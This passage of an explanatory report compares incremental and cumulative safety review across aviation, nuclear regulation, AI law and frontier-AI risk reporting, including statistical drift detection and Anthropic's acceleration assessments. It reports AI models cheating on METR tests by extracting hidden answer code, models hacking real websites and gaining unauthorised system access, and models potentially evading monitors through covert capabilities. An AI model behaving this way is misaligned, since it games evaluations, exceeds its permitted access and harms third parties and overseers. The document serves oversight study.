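However, the FAA committee would also stop later amendments to the standards from influencing that decision. The agency currently considers changes to the aircraft and revisions to the standards together. Under the proposal, a small change to an old design would not become more significant just because the standards had since changed. This would make decisions more predictable but remove a reason to re-examine old designs.

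### Nuclear power: small changes and a limit on the total

American nuclear plants operate under licences supported by a safety analysis report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets an operator change the plant described in the report without the Commission's prior approval, unless the change would alter the technical specifications in the licence or meet any of eight criteria.

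Four of these concern accidents and equipment failures already analysed in the report. The operator needs approval if a change would cause more than a minimal increase in their likelihood or consequences. It also needs approval if the change could lead to a new type of accident, make equipment fail with a different result from those analysed, exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material, or depart from the report's analysis methods.

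Until 1999, any increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident could require approval. The Commission then limited this requirement to increases that were more than "minimal". The change spared operators and regulators a lot of work on trivial changes, but it also allowed many permitted increases to add up.

The operator compares a proposed change with the updated safety report, which includes changes it has already made under the same rule. This rolling baseline, unlike the FDA's, moves without new approval from the regulator. The exception is the design limits on the barriers, which the operator can't alter without approval.

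Industry guidance that the Commission has endorsed shows how this works for radiation doses. An increase counts as minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the margin between the current calculated dose and the legal limit. Suppose the limit is 25 units and the calculated dose is 5. The first change may add 2, a tenth of the remaining 20. The next may add 1.8. After *n* such changes the dose is

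$$25 - 20 \times 0.9^n$$

After ten increases, the dose has risen from 5 to 18. It cannot reach 25, because each permitted increase is smaller than the last. The guidance also prohibits any change that would raise the dose above the value the Commission's reviewers use for that type of accident, which can be well below the legal limit. Small changes can therefore use up much of the safety margin, but not all of it.

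The protection is weaker for equipment failures. Under the guidance, an operator generally needs approval if a change more than doubles the calculated likelihood that a component will malfunction. Three successive changes that each doubled the likelihood would stay within this limit but make a malfunction eight times as likely, although one of the other criteria might stop them.

Operators must report changes under section 50.59 at least every two years, and inspectors examine a sample of them. These checks didn't prevent an expensive mistake at San Onofre in California, where the operator replaced the steam generators largely under section 50.59, although the new ones had more tubes and a different internal support structure. In January 2012 a tube leaked after less than a year of use. Inspectors found unexpected wear in many others, and the plant never restarted. In 2014 the Commission's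 inspector general found that inspectors had missed an opportunity in 2009 to identify weaknesses in the operator's evaluation.

San Onofre, like the 737 MAX, mainly involved several changes made together rather than decades of gradual change. It shows that a limit on each change works only as well as the operator can predict that change's effects.

The Commission has another way of dealing with accumulation. Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers requests to change a plant's licence that rely on estimates of risk. It uses the estimated frequency of damage to the reactor core and of a large early release of radioactive material. For core damage, the guidelines are:

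| Estimated increase per reactor-year | Total risk at which the Commission will normally consider the change |
|---|---|
| less than 1 in 1,000,000 | no calculation of the total needed, unless it may be considerably above 1 in 10,000 |
| between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 | below 1 in 10,000 |
| more than 1 in 100,000 | not normally considered |

The figures for a large early release are ten times lower. Under the guide, operators should also track the cumulative effect of these changes, and the Commission should take it into account.

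Suppose a plant's estimated core damage frequency is 3 in 100,000 a year, and the operator requests changes that each add 0.9 in 1,000,000. Every change is in the smallest category, but after 77 changes the total is just below 1 in 10,000, and the next would take it above that level. A reviewer who tracks the total can see it approaching 1 in 10,000 long before then.

This is possible because engineers have detailed models of how reactor parts fail, but the estimates are uncertain, and the Commission treats the numbers as guidelines rather than exact limits. The nuclear rules may soon change, because the president ordered the Commission in May 2025 to revise its regulations within 18 months.

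### The European Union: a reference model for AI

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It normally requires a full assessment of the most serious risks from an advanced model. A developer can do less if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to occur. It must score at most negligibly higher than the reference on suitable quick tests of relevant abilities. Its design, behaviour, tools and safeguards must also not differ from the reference's in any known way that the developer could reasonably expect to increase the risk.

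The Code limits accumulation by restricting which models can serve as a reference. A reference model must have gone through the full assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code appeared. If a developer fully assesses model A and then releases B as similarly safe, B's lighter treatment doesn't qualify it as the reference for C. The developer must compare C with A or another valid reference, so a series of small differences won't go unnoticed. The exception for models from before the Code weakens this safeguard, because some of them may never have been assessed as thoroughly.

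The Code also requires developers to update a model's safety report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that the argument for accepting its risk has been materially undermined. This can happen after the model gets further training, new tools or more computation for each answer, after people start using it differently, or after a serious incident. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release.

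These triggers can catch accumulated changes because the developer has to ask whether the existing argument still holds for the current model. They could also catch an old model that has become more dangerous because of a new way to use it. A developer must generally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing has changed. A company that underestimates every small change will therefore still have to reassess their combined effect.

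A different rule applies when another company modifies a model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, that company becomes responsible as a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The threshold is meant to identify modifications that effectively create a new model, without placing the same duties on everyone who fine-tunes one.

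This limit applies to each company separately, so a chain of companies could stay below it while together adding far more computation. If the original model took 100 units of computation to train and three companies in turn each added 30, each would have used less than a third of the original amount, but together they would have added 90 percent.

Computation is also a poor measure of some dangerous changes. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards may need far less than a hundredth of the original computation. The Commission's criterion for deciding who has a provider's duties therefore can't be used to show that a modification is harmless.

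### California and New York: what is a substantial modification?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer, so a company can't avoid the law by dividing training into smaller stages. If it trains a model with 90 percent of the threshold amount and then adds 4 percent in each of three updates, it crosses the threshold with the third.

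The law is less clear about models it already covers. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. But the law doesn't define a substantial modification or specify which earlier version to compare it with.

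Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial enough to require a new report. A company could compare each update with the last model it reported on, in which case small changes would eventually add up to a substantial one. If it compared each update only with the previous version, ten modest updates might never require a new report. The attorney general can seek penalties if a large developer breaks its own framework, but that helps little if the framework allows comparison with only the previous version.

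Under SB 53, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which gives outsiders some ability to notice the change. The developer doesn't have to show the total change since the first version.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's approach closely, so it raises the same question about substantial modifications. Neither state requires a regulator to approve a new version before release. A developer that correctly counts all its changes still only has to publish a report, while an airliner or a nuclear plant may need an independent review.

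## When does trajectory review raise false alarms?

A trajectory review raises a false alarm when it flags harmful drift where there is none. Some false alarms happen by chance, when small random variations add up to a large total. Others happen because somebody changed the test, because a model became more capable without becoming more dangerous in the way the reviewer fears, or because the developer dropped a precaution that did no good. A reviewer can estimate how often chance will mislead her, but she has to investigate the other causes case by case and may dismiss a real alarm in the process.

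### How small deviations add up to an alarm

The statistician E. S. Page published the standard method for detecting slow drift in 1954. It is called the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM. A reviewer takes repeated readings of something that should stay the same, such as the share of harmful requests a model answers. She expresses each reading as a distance from the normal level, in standard deviations (a measure of how much readings usually vary), and keeps a running sum:

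$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest deviation and $k$ is an allowance she subtracts each time. The alarm goes off when $S$ exceeds a limit $h$. While nothing has changed, the allowance keeps pulling the sum back towards zero. The sum can't go below zero, so a run of good readings can't hide a later deterioration.

Suppose the allowance is 0.5, the limit is 5, and a model's harmful answers become slightly more common:

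| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Running sum | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.3 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm at the ninth reading, although none of the nine is more than 1.6 standard deviations from normal. A Shewhart chart, the usual alternative, would not, because it raises an alarm only when a single reading is more than 3 standard deviations from normal. Both charts use a fixed baseline, but only the CUSUM takes earlier readings into account.

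Statisticians compare such charts by their average run length, the number of readings they take on average to give an alarm. JMP, which makes statistical software, gives these figures for the settings above:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Single-point chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |

In the top row nothing has changed, so every alarm is false and a higher number is better, while in the other rows a lower number is better. The CUSUM therefore gives fewer false alarms and detects small shifts sooner, but it reacts more slowly to a sudden jump. If the level rises by 4 standard deviations, the single-point chart gives an alarm at the first reading about 84 percent of the time, and the CUSUM only about 7 percent.

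The average of 465 readings applies to a chart with two running sums, one for increases and one for decreases, as *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* explains. A reviewer who worries only about deterioration can drop one of them, which raises the average wait for a false alarm to about 930 readings. A false alarm can still come early. On the single-point chart, where the average wait is 370 readings, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first 100 readings is about 24 percent.

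Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting the allowance at half the shift the reviewer wants to detect. A smaller allowance is better at detecting slow drift but slower to detect large changes. The reviewer can also start the sum at half the limit instead of zero, which makes sense after a change she already has reason to distrust. According to SigmaXL, this cuts the time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the average wait for a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430.

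### Twenty measures and ten releases a year

A general-purpose model needs many charts. If a reviewer keeps 20 independent measures, each with a false alarm every 465 readings, she can expect one somewhere every

$$465 / 20 \approx 23$$

releases. At ten releases a year, that is one every two years and four months. A real shift of one standard deviation in one measure takes about ten releases to show up, which is a whole year.

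She could raise the limit from 5 to about 8, which would bring the average wait for a false alarm across all 20 measures back to roughly 465 releases, but detecting the same shift would then take about 16 releases. Real measures also tend to move together, so she would have fewer separate false alarms than the calculation suggests, though one faulty test setup could set off several charts at once.

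A factory may have hundreds of readings from a stable process to show what is normal, but a developer with only ten earlier releases will typically misjudge the normal level by about 0.3 standard deviations. With correct estimates, the chart gives a false alarm every 465 readings on average. If the true level is 0.25 standard deviations higher than the developer thinks, that average falls to 139, as the table above shows. If the developer instead underestimates the normal variation by a quarter, it falls to around 60.

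Testing each model more thoroughly makes each measurement more precise, but it doesn't increase the number of releases. Reviewers also expect each new model to be more capable than the last, so they have to compare its capability with a rising trend that they estimate from a few models.

### When the measurement changes

A change to a test can look like a change in the model. METR tracks progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had tended to make the weakest models' horizons too short and the strongest models' too long (METR, 2026). The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier ones.

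The mistake made progress look faster than it was. If it had inflated every model's horizon by the same percentage, the growth rate would still have been right. A horizon that falls by 20 percent when corrected was 25 percent too high, which looks like more than five weeks of extra progress if horizons double every four months.

Even without mistakes, the results depend heavily on the method. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Counting every failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success would lower the estimate to 9 hours, even though it would improve the model's record, because the formula would fit a steeper curve that falls to 50 percent success at a shorter task length. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowers the original estimate to just over 7 hours, mainly because the model did so well on a few public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it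 had not trained the model on them.

METR's confidence intervals often run from half the estimate to double it, so the uncertainty about a single model is as large as several months of progress. That uncertainty is too small to explain the long-term growth, but a reviewer can't tell from one high result whether progress has sped up. METR (2026) published a warning by one of the main contributors to the time-horizon research that many people overstate how precise the figures are.

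Adding harder tests can help, but it creates a break in the series. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. The trend was somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. A reviewer therefore needs to run some of the same models on both versions to connect the old figures to the new ones.

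Scoring rules can matter even more. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated by exploiting faults in the tests or using forbidden methods. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depends on how it treats those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
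| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | – |

The first figure suggests no progress over Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, and the last suggests a more than twentyfold increase. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. It used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. That is a sensible way to interpret a poor measurement, but a reviewer can't use the result as evidence that the trend has continued, because METR used the trend to interpret it.

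METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with that test setup. That is a warning in itself, so a reviewer who rejects the 270 hours as an artefact of scoring should still find out why the model cheats more. METR adds that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

### General ability and particular dangers

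Rising capability can look like rising danger in every field. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one score, the Anthropic ECI, adapted from an index by the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 162.1 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. A reviewer who used this score to judge the danger of hacking would rate the two models about equal.

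Anthropic tested models' hacking ability on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, with ten attempts at each. Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits, Mythos 5 produced 132, and Opus 4.8 produced 2. An alarm that Opus 5 had set a new high for hacking danger would have been false, but an alarm about the increase since Opus 4.8 would have been justified.

The obvious remedy is to track a separate trend for each danger. Epoch AI built one for cybersecurity by combining about fifteen benchmarks, and found that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, was a major advance in developing exploits. This approach requires more resources and brings back the problem of having many charts with few data points each.

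A model can behave better than its predecessors and still be more dangerous. In April 2026, Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, meaning that its behaviour best matched what its developers intended, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it goes wrong, and people supervise it less because it usually does well. The rate of misbehaviour alone would show an improvement, so a reviewer also needs to know how much access the model has and how much harm each failure could do.

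### When a precaution was excessive

A developer may remove a restriction because it did little good, but a reviewer who simply counts removed restrictions will see this as erosion. In a reply that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges that catching nearly every dangerous biology request means blocking many harmless ones, enough that biologists joke about it and competitors use it in their sales pitches. Anthropic intends to keep its biology filters strict, but The Next Web reports that it loosened the biology safeguards on one public model in 2026.

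Suppose a filter blocks 1,000 requests a week, of which 10 are malicious. A revised filter allows 900 of the harmless requests and still blocks all 10 malicious ones, so the number of blocks falls by 90 percent without any loss of protection. If the revised filter also lets through 5 of the malicious requests, it blocks 95 requests instead of 100, but the protection is only half as good. The reviewer can't tell from the count which of these happened, so she has to examine a sample of the requests that the new filter allows.

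Opus 5 is a less clear case. Anthropic stopped blocking requests to find vulnerabilities in source code, so that customers could make their own software safer, but otherwise kept the cyber filter from an earlier model. The filter still applies to developing exploits, which an attacker must do after finding a weakness, and this is a good reason not to count the change as a complete loss of protection. But help with finding weaknesses is also useful to attackers, particularly those who can write exploits themselves. Whether an alarm would be false depends on how many such attackers use the model and how many flaws its other users repair.

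### When one jump bends the trend

A single model can sharply change a trend estimated from only a few. Suppose a developer releases a model every two months and each gains 2.5 points on some index, or 15 points a year. Then one gains 7.5. Progress is three times as fast as before when measured from the previous model, but only 1.7 times as fast when averaged over the last three releases. A reviewer who extrapolates will expect a gain of 45 points over the next year from the first measure and 25 from the second. If gains then return to 2.5 points per release, both forecasts will be too high.

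A single jump also leaves later models above the old trend line, even if progress returns to its earlier rate. A reviewer who keeps measuring against that line will flag every later model. Redrawing the line from the new level stops these alarms but accepts the jump as normal, which is the weakness of a rolling baseline. The reviewer should redraw it only if she has good reason to believe that the cause of the jump was harmless.

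### Anthropic looks for acceleration

Anthropic faced this problem when it tried to find out whether AI was speeding up its own research. One condition in its safety policy is that the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of AI, and the company has reworded that condition more than once. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi quotes Anthropic describing the doubling as a potential early warning. In the much more extreme scenario that Anthropic fears most, AI automates AI research so thoroughly that effective scale grows at least a thousandfold within a year.

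With Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic began using its index to measure the pace. The calculation draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It estimates how able each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time, so it can compare two models that didn't take exactly the same tests. Anthropic then plots its most capable models over time, divides the trend into an earlier and a later part, and compares the slopes:

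$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{\text{points gained per year, later part}}{\text{points gained per year, earlier part}}$$

A ratio of 2 means the score is rising twice as fast as before. Anthropic tried splitting the trend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86, which is close to the criterion, to 4.3, which is far beyond it.

Anthropic recognised that this might be a false alarm. The trend contained only a few models, and few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Another reasonable choice of benchmarks could have made the jump larger or smaller. The company removed groups of benchmarks and models to see whether the ratio changed. It also repeated the calculation for each earlier release, using only the data available at the time, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. Anthropic concluded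 that the trend had bent upwards, but by an amount that varied significantly with the data and method.

Other signs also pointed towards acceleration. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its systems, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Code added per engineer was constant from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. But more code does not necessarily mean faster progress, particularly if AI makes it easy to write code that matters little.

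### Why Anthropic judged the criterion unmet

Anthropic accepted that progress had sped up, but not that AI had doubled its pace. It gave four reasons, which vary in strength.

Anthropic had traced the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers. The people involved said in interviews that the AI models available at the time had not helped significantly. This is the most direct evidence, but Anthropic admits it is the hardest to support publicly because the details are commercially sensitive. The company gave outside reviewers more information.

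Anthropic also pointed out that the slope reflects past work. The jump to Mythos Preview came from the work that went into building it, so any help from AI must have come from earlier models. This is a good reason not to blame Mythos Preview for the bend, but it also means that the index gives a late warning. If Mythos Preview did speed up research, the effect would appear only in the scores of later models, and Anthropic might need scores from several of those models to be confident.

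The third reason concerns the difference between productive researchers and rapid progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so making them four times as productive doesn't make progress four times as fast. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace this way would require about ten times the gain in productivity it had observed. A simple formula shows how much depends on this estimate. If researchers become $u$ times as productive, progress becomes

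$$u^{\,a}$$

times as fast, where $a$ shows how strongly progress depends on the researchers. Anthropic's estimate corresponds to an $a$ of about 0.19:

| $a$ | Progress if staff are 4 times as productive | Progress if staff are 12 times as productive | Productivity needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times | 38 times |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 10 times |
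| 0.5 | 2 times | 3.5 times | 4 times |

If $a$ is 0.5, the staff's fourfold estimate implies a doubling. Staff later gave a twelvefold estimate for a more capable internal model, which implies a doubling if $a$ is above about 0.28. But if staff overestimate the help they get, which is easy to do, progress is slower than the table suggests. Neither the productivity figure nor $a$ is known well enough to determine whether there has been a doubling.

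Anthropic investigated early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were smaller than they first appeared, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. Such follow-up helps guard against exaggeration but, as Anthropic notes, checking only the positive claims introduces some selection bias. It would not have found contributions that nobody had noticed.

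Anthropic relied most on its staff's daily experience that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. One of 18 people surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so this time. It also said that it had less confidence in its overall conclusion than for any earlier model.

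### Was the alarm false?

Later results fit the idea of a single jump fairly well. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on the old trend, though neither was Anthropic's most capable model. In July, Opus 5 became the first Opus model to score above the trend. Anthropic did not interpret this as further acceleration, because Opus 5 was about level with Mythos 5 and Anthropic's staff adopted it more slowly than they probably would have adopted a much better research tool. It called the picture inconclusive. Model 2, a more capable internal model, scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress.

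The increase was larger on another test, in which Anthropic asked models to find the underlying cause of research problems that its staff had already solved. The test left out problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. Mythos Preview solved 54.8 percent, Mythos 5 50.3 percent and Model 2 62.8 percent. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. The fall from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 suggests that differences of a few points mean little, but Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is harder to dismiss.

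In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic again judged that AI had not doubled the pace of progress, but SiliconANGLE reports that the company was less confident than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw signs that its models' ability to conduct research was accelerating.

Before that report, in May 2026, METR (2026) had reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. It found the staff survey too small and poorly framed, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it, an acceleration that a reviewer who waits for full automation would miss.

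METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of later evidence such as its own tests. It reached the same mixed verdict in *METR's Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of Anthropic's planned changes. So METR disputed how Anthropic reached its conclusion more than the conclusion itself. In its review of the August report, METR went further and found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold.

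thezvi finds it hard to reconcile the nearly straight trend with how quickly AI seems to be advancing. He considers the possibility that progress is getting harder, which would partly hide the help from AI, but thinks it a stretch as an explanation. If it is the explanation, the index could keep rising at the old rate only because AI made up for the slowdown. As in the earlier example of a chip shortage, the threshold would not be met. But the company would already depend heavily on AI for its research, which is what a reviewer might most want to know.

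In November Anthropic declared the threshold met. That doesn't show whether the April alarm was true or false, because the declaration rested on the acceleration Anthropic expected and concerned a period seven months later. The strongest evidence that the alarm was false is still the interviews about who made the advances, which outsiders cannot check. If Anthropic published a dated history of those advances, including what AI contributed to each, other researchers could judge whether the bend in the trend was an early sign or a coincidence.

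### What false alarms cost

A false alarm can delay a release that would have made people safer. If a reviewer stops every update while she investigates, she also stops repairs to filters and security flaws. As the simulations of approval rules showed, strict tests can keep a worse version in use for longer. A company can reduce these delays by letting urgent repairs through, but it then has to decide which updates really are repairs.

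Frequent false alarms also teach people to ignore warnings. Suppose 1 release in 100 begins a harmful drift, and a test detects 80 percent of these cases but also gives an alarm for 5 percent of harmless releases. On average, 100 releases will produce about 0.8 true alarms and 5 false ones. Only about 14 percent of alarms will be true, so staff will find no harmful drift in most of their investigations. If investigating a true alarm always prevents the harm, investigations are still worthwhile as long as an undetected drift would cost more than about 7 times as much as an investigation.

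Filtering out false alarms may also remove true ones. Anthropic uses AI models to check records of what its other models do, and a second stage removes common kinds of false alarm. According to thezvi, this reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also lost most of the true ones. The second stage can still be worthwhile. Suppose the first stage produces 18,500 false alerts and 10 true ones, and the second reduces these to 100 and 4. Anthropic's researchers examine about 50 cases a week, so they would need about seven years to read the original list and about two weeks to read the shorter one. thezvi worries that the missed cases might follow a pattern that a model could exploit.

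Repeated alarms create pressure to raise the limit. Anthropic used to report research tests because failing them showed that a model was clearly too weak to be dangerous. By July 2026, its recent models had passed the thresholds on all but two of these tests. Anthropic reasonably stopped relying on them for its decision, since a high score had never proved that a model was dangerous. But the decision now depends more on staff judgment, which Anthropic admits is difficult to explain to outsiders.

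thezvi accepts that companies sometimes have good evidence for loosening a rule. He thinks they should need much stronger evidence when a model is about to reach the limit, and should sometimes bear the cost of obeying a rule that now seems wrong. Otherwise every true alarm will face the same objections as the false ones, from people who want to release the model.

A missed warning can do much more harm than a false alarm. thezvi reports that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs. In three incidents they hacked real websites, which Anthropic discovered only when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's problems became known. These failures could have been caught without predicting a trend, so they show the danger of weak monitoring more than the danger of ignoring drift. With drift, the damage may also grow while the reviewer waits for better evidence.

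Anthropic plans to strengthen its security, monitor all critical AI development and test its models' alignment more systematically by the time it reaches the doubling threshold. If it responds to a false alarm, it does this work sooner than necessary and may have less time for other research. But AI may be speeding up the company's research before those protections are ready if it dismisses a true alarm.

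## How can step review and cumulative review be combined?

A developer can check each release quickly and, every few months, do a slower review of all its models together. Anthropic does roughly this, with a system card for a new model and periodic Risk Reports on its models as a group. Problems can still go unnoticed between the slow reviews, and each review may rely too heavily on the last. Other designs schedule the slow review according to how much has changed, make approvals expire, limit total risk, or keep an old version for comparison.

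### What Risk Reports add to system cards

GovAI explains that Risk Reports go further than system cards by assessing overall and marginal risk. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers every model in public use on a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. For each type of catastrophe it considers, Anthropic analyses the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

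In each report, Anthropic must also describe noteworthy cases in which its safeguards departed from its previous description, even temporarily, and reconsider decisions to use powerful models internally between reports in light of what it has learned since. A safeguard on an old model can weaken without any new release, so the change might not be covered in a system card.

An unreleased model belongs in the report if Anthropic determines that it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well above those of models in earlier reports. This includes, at a minimum, any model the company uses internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. An unreleased model that is dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology doesn't have to appear. This exemption is reasonable as long as nobody outside the company can use or steal the model.

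Anthropic must publish a separate analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. For an internal model with significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model poses those risks. Staff may have been using the model for some time before that determination.

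Version 3's rule for public releases originally compared a new model with those in the last Risk Report, but version 3.4 also allows comparison with models analysed in a system card or other public document. If every release comes with such an analysis, the baseline moves each time, and a series of modest improvements may never require a separate assessment. The next Risk Report would still cover them, but that could be seven months later if Anthropic released a model the day after one report's coverage date and published its reports six months apart.

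### The August 2026 report

The August report's coverage date was 15 July, so it did not have to cover Claude Opus 5, which came out later that month. It did cover Model 2, which Axios reports Anthropic does not plan to release. According to thezvi, Anthropic considers Model 2 somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but the step between them was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. A review limited to public releases would have missed what may have been the company's most capable model.

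To assess the risk from misalignment, Anthropic separates harmful tendencies it already knows about from unknown ones that could be severe. It then divides the unknown ones into pervasive tendencies, which would appear in a broad range of situations, and tendencies that appear only in particular contexts. The total risk from these three sources is

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i\,h_i\,u_i$$

where $p$ is the probability that the problem exists, $h$ is the harm to expect if it does, and $u$ is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. thezvi accepts that this is true by definition but doesn't know how anyone could measure the quantities. Anthropic mostly rates them in words, such as "low" and "somewhat likely".

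Experience with earlier models supports the claim that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. In Claim 3.1, Anthropic reasons that it trained its earlier models in similar ways and would probably have noticed such a problem in them, but found none. The experiments, training analysis and direct tests described earlier provide the rest of the support.

All of this depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them undermine Anthropic's tests and monitoring without leaving evidence. The company's evidence is that its models are bad at difficult reasoning they don't write down and at disguising their actions. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but points out that this evidence comes from tests, which a model with covert capabilities might recognise as tests.

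Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Suppose it estimates a 1 percent chance of an unknown problem and expects safeguards to miss 20 percent of the harm. If the model can hide its behaviour, the true figures might be 5 percent and 60 percent. The risk would then be 15 times as high, because the same mistake affects both numbers.

Anthropic also relies on its safeguards, arguing that a model would probably need many attempts to cause a catastrophe and that monitoring would catch at least one. It considers eight ways a catastrophe could happen, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or poisoning its successors' training data. thezvi doubts that dealing with eight listed dangers is much evidence about an unlisted one, and thinks the events that led to the Hugging Face attack were less deliberate than most of the eight.

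Axios reports that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. thezvi explains that the company's claims about unintended misalignment would have supported "very low", but Anthropic chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. He adds that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so the total could not be lower.

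The rating had not reflected an earlier increase in risk. In April, Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview between Risk Reports and called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. Someone who followed only the ratings would have seen no change in April and a sudden rise in August.

A later review can also correct an earlier one. The Next Web reports that Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in the biology filters on platforms its contractors used. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it now rates its models' weapons risk in February as "low", not the "very low" it published at the time. A reviewer who kept the original rating as a baseline would mistake this correction for an increase in risk since February.

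### When is a clean record good evidence?

Finding no problems in earlier models is good evidence only if the developer would probably have found any that existed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its training method is faulty and causes a hidden problem in half of its models. Otherwise, the method causes no such problems. Five models in a row then appear clean. If the tests detect the problem in 90 percent of the models that have it, the chance that the method is faulty falls to about 5 percent. If they detect it in only 10 percent, the chance falls only to 44 percent, and it would take 58 apparently clean models in a row to reach 5 percent.

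Even that calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the tests miss problems independently. If every model can fool the same test in the same way, a longer record adds almost no evidence. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may have harmful aims, discusses this issue in relation to Anthropic's April assessment of Mythos Preview. The assessment concluded that the model had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. That conclusion is convincing only if the tests would reliably have revealed such tendencies.

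Anthropic has already had to correct its record. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system in January 2026. Anthropic discovered this only in August, so it was unaware of the incident when its February Risk Report used experience with earlier models as evidence, weeks after the access occurred.

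Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the January incident because it left out some tests in which the model had internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incident of similar severity. That makes the rest of the record more convincing for this kind of incident, though a search for signs of internet access provides little evidence about other misconduct.

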